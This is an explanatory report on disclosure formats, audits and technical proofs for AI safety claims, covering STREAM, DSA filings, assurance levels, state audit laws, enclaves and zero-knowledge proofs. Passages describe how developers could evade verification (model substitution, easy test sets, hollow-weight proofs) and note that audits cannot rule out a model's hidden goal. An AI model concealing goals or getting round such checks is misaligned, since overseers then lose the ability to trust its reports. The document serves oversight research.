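CycloneDX and SPDX began as formats for software bills of materials, which are lists of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search these lists to find which of its products contain that component. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. If a dataset turns out to contain illegal images, for example, a company with good records could quickly find every model it had trained on that dataset.

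*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such records depend on the developer's honesty. It describes one tool, ALOHA, that builds a bill of materials from the details on a model's Hugging Face page. This saves work but copies any mistake on the page into the new record. The paper's own system instead writes the record while it trains the model, and signs the record so that later changes are detectable.

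MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released the Croissant format in 2024. A Croissant record describes a dataset precisely enough for software to find the files, load them and interpret their structure. It can also include a fingerprint for each file, so researchers can confirm that they have the same data as the person who wrote the record. An optional extension covers how people collected and labelled the data.

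A Croissant record doesn't show which models used the dataset, so its value for AI disclosure depends on developers linking to it. For example, OpenAI could have linked to one in its training-data summary to identify the version of Common Crawl.

*Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, proposes the Hazard-Aware System Card. The card lists each known hazard, its probability and the safeguards against it, along with a history of fixes. Each hazard gets a number, such as ASH-2025-0142. In the paper's example, users of a health chatbot get dangerous advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer gives the problem that number, tightens the safeguards and publishes version 1.3 of the card with the number beside the fix.

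A version history can also be useful because a program could flag any gaps in it. The one in the example lists versions 1.3, 1.2 and 1.0, but not 1.1. Only the developer could explain whether version 1.1 ever existed.

Companies could also use the card to control their own releases. Software could block a new version if the card has no security contact, if a hazard has no recorded response, or if the safeguards have reverted to an older version. A developer could satisfy the hazard rule by entering any response, however ineffective.

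Sidhpurwala and colleagues would let each company assign its own hazard numbers until a central body exists to do it. They concede that this could produce overlapping numbers and confusion, which would defeat much of the purpose of an identifier.

### The EU's word-processor file

The EU's training-data form has numbered sections and specific questions, but it is a six-page .docx file that developers mostly fill in with prose. Blankvoort and colleagues found that developers returned it in different formats, including PDFs and a web page, and that Microsoft's similar document used different section numbers and questions.

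The format prevents most automatic checks. No software rejects a summary that is missing a section, though an online form could. Nobody can reliably search by computer for every developer that used Common Crawl but didn't name the version, or for every answer that changed since last year. Blankvoort and colleagues had to score each summary by hand, and a second person verified the scores.

They recommend structured fields for the document's version, its publication date and links to earlier versions. They also suggest that the AI Office host all summaries on one website, with an online form to guide developers. This would make the summaries easy to find, and the office could make some fields compulsory. These changes alone would not stop a developer from entering "general-interest content" as a source.

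### STREAM and tests for chemical and biological risks

A format for test results has to specify which details matter. STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025).

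| Group | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger the test concerns, which results would raise or remove concern, a sample question |
| Test and marking | Number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, how well markers agreed |
| Getting the model to perform | Exact version, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Results | Averages, uncertainty, number of runs |
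| Comparison | Human scores, who the people were and how they took the test |
| Interpretation | Overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, time allowed for review before release |

A report can meet each criterion fully, partly or not at all. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses the reporting, not the test, so a thorough account of a poor test could score well.

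Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, before it existed. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Two of the researchers usually scored each test independently, and all three settled disagreements together. The companies could comment before publication. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so 23 were left to compare.

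Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-documented test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of the 19 that applied. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. A report that combined the best practices of all three would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met 8.

No report met the other seven. None included a sample question or a full account of how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model. None specified what result would have shown its conclusion to be wrong, which an outsider needs to know to test the conclusion.

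Missing details affected what readers could learn from OpenAI's results on a test of virology skills. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress, but it had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others. The virology comparison favours the model, which took an easier version of the test than the experts did.

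These results cover models that companies replaced long ago. No known public assessment scores 2026 reports against STREAM, so it is unclear whether the standard has improved them.

### Claim inventories and disclosure tiers

STREAM applies to one kind of test. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a claim inventory that would cover any claim about an advanced model's safety in a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers would list each claim with its scope, the evidence needed to evaluate it, and one of three disclosure tiers.

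| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough material to rerun the test | A normal scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Confidential reviewers, while the public gets a summary and reasons for the secrecy | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only |

The tiers come with a rule that a claim must shrink when its authors can't show the evidence. Suppose that Larkspur's developer wants to write, "Larkspur 3 is below our danger threshold for biological weapons." If it publishes the test, it can make the claim and let others challenge it. If only confidential reviewers see the test, it could write:

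"Larkspur 3 scored below our threshold on 400 questions. Reviewers confidentially examined the questions and scoring and published a statement on whether they were adequate."

If nobody outside may see the test, the developer has to give up the conclusion:

"We also ran an internal test that we cannot show to anyone outside the company. We mention it as background and draw no conclusion from it about our threshold."

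Researchers might choose a more confidential tier than their evidence justifies, so reviewers could challenge the choice. For the most sensitive claims, a panel of five to seven university researchers and staff from government safety institutes would examine the evidence. Anyone who had worked with the developer in the past five years would have to step aside. The first trial would cover at most five papers a year, a realistic limit but a very small share of the safety claims companies make.

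Vishwarupe and colleagues designed the inventory for human reviewers, but it would also work as a structured file. If the file had one field for the tier and another for the type of claim, a program could flag any restricted claim that a model is below a threshold.

A more basic limitation is that the proposal covers only conference papers. A developer can publish the same claim in a system card without NeurIPS's approval, and the conference is not publicly known to have adopted the inventory. Companies could still apply the rule to their own documents.

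### Adoption by industry and standards bodies

Croissant is the most widely adopted format, mainly because the dataset websites Hugging Face and Kaggle generate Croissant records for many of the datasets they host. Since 2025, NeurIPS has also required a Croissant record with new datasets submitted to its datasets and benchmarks track.

AI bills of materials have spread more slowly. Vandendriessche and colleagues blame a lack of easy-to-use tools, the effort of keeping records current, and competition between the CycloneDX and SPDX formats, which are not fully compatible. They cite a survey in which only about half of respondents were familiar even with software bills of materials, which are older.

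Official bodies have mostly worked on vocabulary and management. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its "Zero Drafts" project, which prepares early texts for standards organisations to develop. One of the first topics was how to document datasets and models. The same year, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC 12792, which provides common terms for the kinds of information people may need about an AI system. Shared terms make it easier to agree on a shared file format, but that is a separate step.

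ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's better-known AI standard, covers how an organisation manages AI. Sidhpurwala and colleagues think auditors could use system cards as evidence when assessing a company against it. But a company could pass such an audit without publishing any records.

A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing technical standards for the AI Act's high-risk rules. It missed the original 2025 deadline. Its first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management within companies. None of these efforts is known to have produced a compulsory file format for AI disclosures.

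### The EU's database of content-moderation decisions

The EU already requires companies to file another kind of disclosure in a structured format. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain each decision to remove or restrict users' content and file the explanation in the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which anyone can search and download. The database does not include the content itself, so readers depend on what platforms enter in the fields.

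The structured format did not prevent platforms from filing boilerplate. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined early filings. One compulsory field is for the facts behind the decision and has room for thousands of characters. Google Shopping entered the same general paragraph there in 99.5% of its filings. TikTok entered a similar but shorter statement, "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations", in 98.5%. Platforms left the optional field for a link to the relevant rule empty 99.9% of the time.

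AliExpress showed that specific answers were possible by, for example, telling one seller that the brand name on a product was wrong. Nobody has measured how much boilerplate platforms used before the database existed, so the database may have reduced it somewhat. But a compulsory field clearly wasn't enough to produce informative answers.

The form is part of the problem. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) examined the form's 17 categories, 14 of which name a type of harm or illegal content. One of the other three is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", whose subcategories include nudity and prohibited goods. These subcategories overlap with the specific categories, so a platform can often choose the vague category and still be correct.

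Ranucci and colleagues also had an AI model sort passages from 31 services' rules into the 17 categories. It used the vague category more than any other, for 21.4% of its assignments, although it had no legal risk to avoid. This is weak evidence, because a human reader agreed with only about 30% of the model's specific category choices in a small sample. The overlap in the form itself is much stronger evidence, since anyone can check it by reading the form.

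*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that the form has no dedicated field for action against an account, so platforms file such cases as "other". In late 2025, more than three-quarters of Facebook's and Instagram's filings still fell under "other", and all of those concerned accounts.

### What the structured filings revealed

The database has been much more useful for finding contradictions. Platforms must also publish periodic reports with totals. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared these reports with the database for its first 100 days, when the reports had no common format, and found widespread inconsistencies. The EU has since introduced a standard, machine-readable template. The first reports using it were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*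 (2026).

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) used programs to compare the platforms' transparency reports with 630 million database filings from eight platforms. The table shows how often platforms acted on their own initiative to enforce their terms in the second half of 2025, and its two columns should match.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
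|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

The comparison can't show which figure is right. Some actions may be in the wrong category. For example, Snapchat filed almost 1.8 million actions in the database as responses to legal notices from users, but counted fewer than 3,000 such actions in its report. Even if all 1.8 million belonged in the table, about 17 million actions would still be missing from the database.

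YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.0015, meaning that it caught about one or two of every 1,000 items that broke the rules. Both figures can be true, because if only 1.1% of items break the rules, a program that never flags anything is right 98.9% of the time. YouTube may have calculated recall in an unusual way, but without the recall field, readers would have seen only an impressive accuracy figure.

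Some platforms still filed incorrectly under the new template. It requires accuracy figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. Trujillo and colleagues had to correct formatting problems before running some of their comparisons.

Ranucci and colleagues want to add a compulsory field for the kind of rule a platform enforced, such as a ban on harmful content or a condition for opening an account. They would also make the existing optional fields compulsory. The filings from Google Shopping and TikTok suggest that new fields should offer a list of distinct answers wherever possible, because platforms can fill a compulsory text box with anything.

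AI regulators could also copy the practice of collecting the same fact in two places. OpenAI's California and EU summaries give different start dates for its data collection, but a reader has to open both documents to notice. If both governments required the start date in a fixed field, a program could flag the difference on the day OpenAI filed the second summary.

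## Audits and technical proofs of disclosed claims

A structured record lets a program catch contradictions, but it doesn't help when the evidence has to stay secret. For example, Larkspur 2.1's developer claims that the model refused 96% of the 1,200 requests in its weapons test, but those requests could be too dangerous to publish. The developer could show the evidence in confidence to an auditor, who could then publish a conclusion. It could also produce a technical proof that the test gave this result, without revealing the model.

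### What an auditor has to see

The material an auditor needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the auditor needs | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused 96% of requests | Requests, answers, marking rules, exact version, results of earlier runs | The company reports the best of several runs |
| A filter blocks 99% of jailbreaks | The system with the filter on and off, the jailbreaks, logs from real use | The filter gets credit for the model's own refusals, or is off for some customers |
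| The training data contained no pirated books | The dataset, training logs, records of computing power used | The company shows a clean dataset but trained on another one |

To check the 96% figure, the auditor could start by re-marking a sample of the answers. The developer counted 1,152 refusals and 48 failures. Suppose she re-marks 300 randomly chosen refusals and agrees with every one. By the rule of three, at most about 1% of the 1,152, or about 12 answers, are likely to be mismarked, so the true refusal rate is at least about 95%. She would still have to put some of the requests to the model herself to establish that the answers came from Larkspur 2.1.

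### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an audit establishes. Miles Brundage also led the 2020 paper on verifiable claims.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
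| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Careless practice, cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years; full access to models, data and decisions | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
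| 4. Very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, tests of hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At level 1, she mostly accepts what the company tells her. At level 2, she gathers most of the evidence herself but assumes nobody is actively deceiving her. Until level 4, she does not plan for a company that will cheat whenever it can.

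An audit of Larkspur would probably need to be at level 2, where auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. METR's ten-day assessment of Mythos 5.1, which relied mainly on information from Anthropic, looks closer to level 1.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier developers meet level 1 and that the most advanced reach level 2 soon. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They called level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

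They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. If Larkspur's developer replaced its filter or released version 2.2, the certificate would lose its status until the auditor had reviewed the change.

### Audit law in California, New York and Illinois

Of the three states with laws on frontier developers, only Illinois makes them hire an auditor.

| State | Law | Must developers hire an auditor? | Main dates |
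|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed 9 September 2026 | No | Criteria for approved auditors by 1 January 2028; public registry by 1 January 2029 |
| New York | RAISE Act, amended 27 March 2026 | No | Enforcement from January 2027 |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed July 2026 | Yes, every year | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

California is regulating auditors before it requires audits. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them, but developers don't have to use one. An audit that follows the resulting standards can count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI, but it won't settle the case. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law, and anyone will be able to report them for misconduct, according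 to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the original New York bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), instead requires them only to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Virginia legislators have ordered a study of licensing for AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

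*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require such audits. The requirement applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. That section repeats SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements, so an auditor has a reason to check a published claim like Larkspur's 96%, though the Act doesn't explicitly require her to rerun any test.

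Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The state doesn't specify which format, so two developers could comply by publishing files that no single program can compare.

### Choosing, paying and publishing

In Illinois the developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the audit, but it can't tie the fee to the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. California will apply similar payment rules to its approved organisations. These rules prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year.

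Brundage and colleagues raise the same concern and point out that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. At level 3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

The Transparency Coalition is more optimistic, because auditors depend on their reputations. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's fraudulent accounts. The collapse shows that a failed audit can ruin an auditor, but that risk didn't stop Andersen from approving the accounts.

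Finding independent auditors is hard because many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. Excluding all of them might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but let other specialists take part if they disclose their holdings. Recent employees could work on narrow technical questions.

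Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their income. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and the industry may not have many more than that. An earlier draft of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final version bars them only while they are taking part in the audit.

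The Illinois schedule won't help, because the first audits can begin on the day California's criteria are due and a year before California's registry has to open. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few exist for AI. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1 as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI.

An Illinois developer must publish a summary of the auditor's findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to work on its premises. These limits protect secrets but could make it harder for the auditor to justify a disputed finding later. State officials also receive a redacted report, and the Act doesn't clearly entitle them to the full one.

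### A signed record of training

Technical proofs let software check some of what readers would otherwise have to take from a company or an auditor. The simplest is a signed record of how someone trained a model. Vandendriessche and colleagues designed their AIBoMGen system as a neutral platform that trains the model and writes the record itself:

1. An engineer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. She can't upload her own training code.
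2. The platform trains the model in a container, which is an isolated software environment, and records the settings and the environment.
3. It calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each important file, including the dataset, the starting model, the trained model and the performance figures.
4. It puts the hashes in a record and signs it with a private key.
5. It writes a bill of materials that refers to this record, and signs that too.

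Anyone with the platform's public key can confirm that the platform signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. Someone who also has the dataset can compare its hash with the recorded one, which would expose a developer that had swapped in a cleaner dataset after training.

The record partly solves the problem of incomplete training-data summaries, because it covers every dataset the engineer supplied for that run, including any she might have preferred not to mention. But if she started from an already trained model, the record identifies that model without revealing what data went into it. A novelist also can't tell from a dataset's hash whether the dataset contains her book. An auditor would have to search the dataset, and the hash would then confirm that it was the one used in the run.

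In tests on a single computer, the signed bill of materials took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds to produce. That was about 3% of the total time for the shortest job and 0.2% for the longest, which lasted less than four minutes. Hashing a huge dataset would take longer because the program has to read all of it, but training a large model on that data would take far longer than the hashing.

The restrictions on developers are a bigger obstacle than the time. AIBoMGen handles only approved training procedures for fairly simple tasks, such as classifying images, using Google's TensorFlow software. Frontier developers write their own training code and run it on their own machines. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform, but a large developer would have to change how it trains models to use one.

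The signature proves that the files match the ones the platform recorded. It doesn't prove that the data was lawful or of good quality, since stolen or deliberately poisoned data also gets a valid hash. Someone who controlled the platform's code or signing key could sign a false record. The system doesn't yet hash its own code, though the paper suggests adding this. The record stops at training, so it can't show which model the company later gave to customers.

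### Trusted hardware

With trusted hardware, readers rely on a chip's maker instead of a platform's operator. Some processors can create an enclave, a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. To confirm Larkspur's 96%, the developer would load the encrypted model into an enclave along with the requests and the marking program. The chip would hash the program, and the program would hash the model and the requests before running the test. The chip would then sign an attestation that this program, given these files, counted 1,152 refusals out of 1,200. Outsiders could check the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate without seeing the model.

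An enclave can also keep an auditor's questions secret from the developer, which stops the developer from training its model on them. Brundage and colleagues describe a test of this two-way secrecy involving Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. So far, the test has covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Other researchers have applied trusted hardware to other claims. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe Atlas, which logs training and use on Intel hardware, and Laminator, which produces signed statements about a model's properties. AICert links a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to the data and settings used to adjust it. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that such tools need special equipment, cost more and tie users to one supplier. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in Intel's enclaves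 that can leak secrets through side effects such as timing.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a company did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The proof needs no special chip. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a procedure in which the company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. An auditor sends an input, and the company returns the model's output with a proof. The auditor's software then checks the proof against the commitment, which would expose a company that had switched to a cheaper model.

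Checking can be fast because most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and it is easier to check a product than to calculate it. Suppose a company claims that A × B = C. A verifier can choose a random column of numbers, r, and check whether:

A(Br) = Cr

If C is not the product of A and B, this test will almost always fail. When A has 512 rows and 4,096 columns and B is 4,096 by 4,096, direct calculation takes about 8.6 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 21 million. A full proof system also has to hide B and handle the steps that aren't matrix multiplications, which adds a great deal of work for the company. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a proof of matrix multiplication whose complexity grows with the size of A and B, not with the number of multiplications.

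*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditor choose texts and receive a proof of how well a committed model performs on them. Because the method tests the finished model, the amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on how long training took.

| Model size | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds | Less than half a second |
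| 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Less than half a second |

These times are for 512-token texts and include only the operations the method covers, so a complete proof could take longer. Proofs may also be possible for models with more than 13 billion parameters, since the 2025 paper also presents ZK-DeepSeek, a system for a "large-scale" language model.

The proof establishes only correct execution. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) defines this as showing the verifier that some weights matching the commitment produce this output from this input. The paper warns that those weights might do almost no real computation, so a valid proof doesn't guarantee that a genuine language model produced the output. It also doesn't show that the input was a sensible test.

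### The 96% claim under both methods

Suppose Larkspur's developer hires an auditor. She reads the 1,200 requests, finds them realistic, regrades a sample of answers and reruns the test. She counts 1,149 refusals instead of 1,152, a difference that could come from randomness in the model's answers. She reports publicly that the result holds for version 2.1 with its filters off. Readers have to trust her skill and independence, and trust that the company gave her the real version 2.1.

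Suppose the developer uses zero-knowledge proofs instead. It publishes commitments to its weights and to the requests, then produces a proof for each of the 1,200 answers. Based on published times, if Larkspur had 13 billion parameters and every request and answer fitted into 512 tokens, producing all the proofs would take about 44 hours and checking them would take at most ten minutes.

But the proofs don't show whether each answer was a refusal. The developer could use a program to classify the answers and prove that it ran correctly, but the program might still misclassify some. The developer could also commit to 1,200 easy requests that any model would refuse. No proof would reveal this, though an auditor who read the requests would notice at once.

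The proofs are better than the auditor at tying a result to particular weights. If the developer also had to prove some of its answers to customers against the same commitment, outsiders could detect a substitution. Suppose that it secretly used another model for 5% of answers. With 59 random checks, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.95^59 = 95%

This works only if the developer has to give each answer before it learns which ones it will have to prove.

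| Method | What it can confirm about Larkspur | What it leaves open | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The test was reasonable and gave about 96% | Whatever the company hid from her | The auditor and, at lower levels, the company |
| AIBoMGen record | Which files went into training and which model came out | The refusal rate, and whether the data was lawful | The platform's operator, code and key |
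| Trusted hardware | This marking program counted 1,152 refusals | Whether the test was relevant and customers use this model | The chip and its maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights gave these answers | Whether the test was relevant and customers use this model | The mathematics and the software |

The best arrangement would combine methods. An auditor could judge the requests and the grading rules, an enclave could run the test without exposing the model, and random proofs could then show that the product uses the tested weights.

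### Cost, leaks and empty audits

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A $1 million audit would cost any company covered by the Illinois requirement at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Even a level 1 audit, estimated at $300,000, could be too expensive for a small firm that sells hiring software, so it would need a narrower audit of one or two claims.

Computing time is a much more serious problem for zero-knowledge proofs. Running a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens takes roughly 13 trillion calculations, which a modern data-centre chip can finish in well under a second. Proving the result took 131 seconds. A company could accept that delay for a yearly safety test, but not for every customer's question. *NanoZK* is therefore meant for occasional high-stakes decisions, later audits and random checks.

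Companies also fear that auditors will leak their secrets, especially if the same firm audits their competitors. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers, using secure rooms, monitored computers and contracts with penalties. They suggest dividing sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees everything.

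*NanoZK* hides the company's weights from the auditor but reveals the auditor's questions to the company. Auditors can address this by using fresh questions each time or by running the test in an enclave.

The hardest objection to answer is that audits may become a formality. Some of New York's hiring audits used randomly generated scores, which shows how little a required audit can establish. In Illinois, a developer could write a vague framework, follow it and receive an accurate report that it had complied. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that inspects auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. These measures would expose careless auditors but wouldn't make a vague promise testable.

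Readers may also expect more from an audit than it can deliver. Seth and Sankarapu borrow the term "audit gap" from financial auditing, where it means the difference between what auditors can verify and what the public thinks they have verified. An auditor who confirms every refusal in Larkspur's weapons test still hasn't shown that the model lacks a hidden goal. The Illinois Act at least requires auditors to report their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. A careful reader could use those details to estimate which assurance level an audit reached, unless the developer redacts them.
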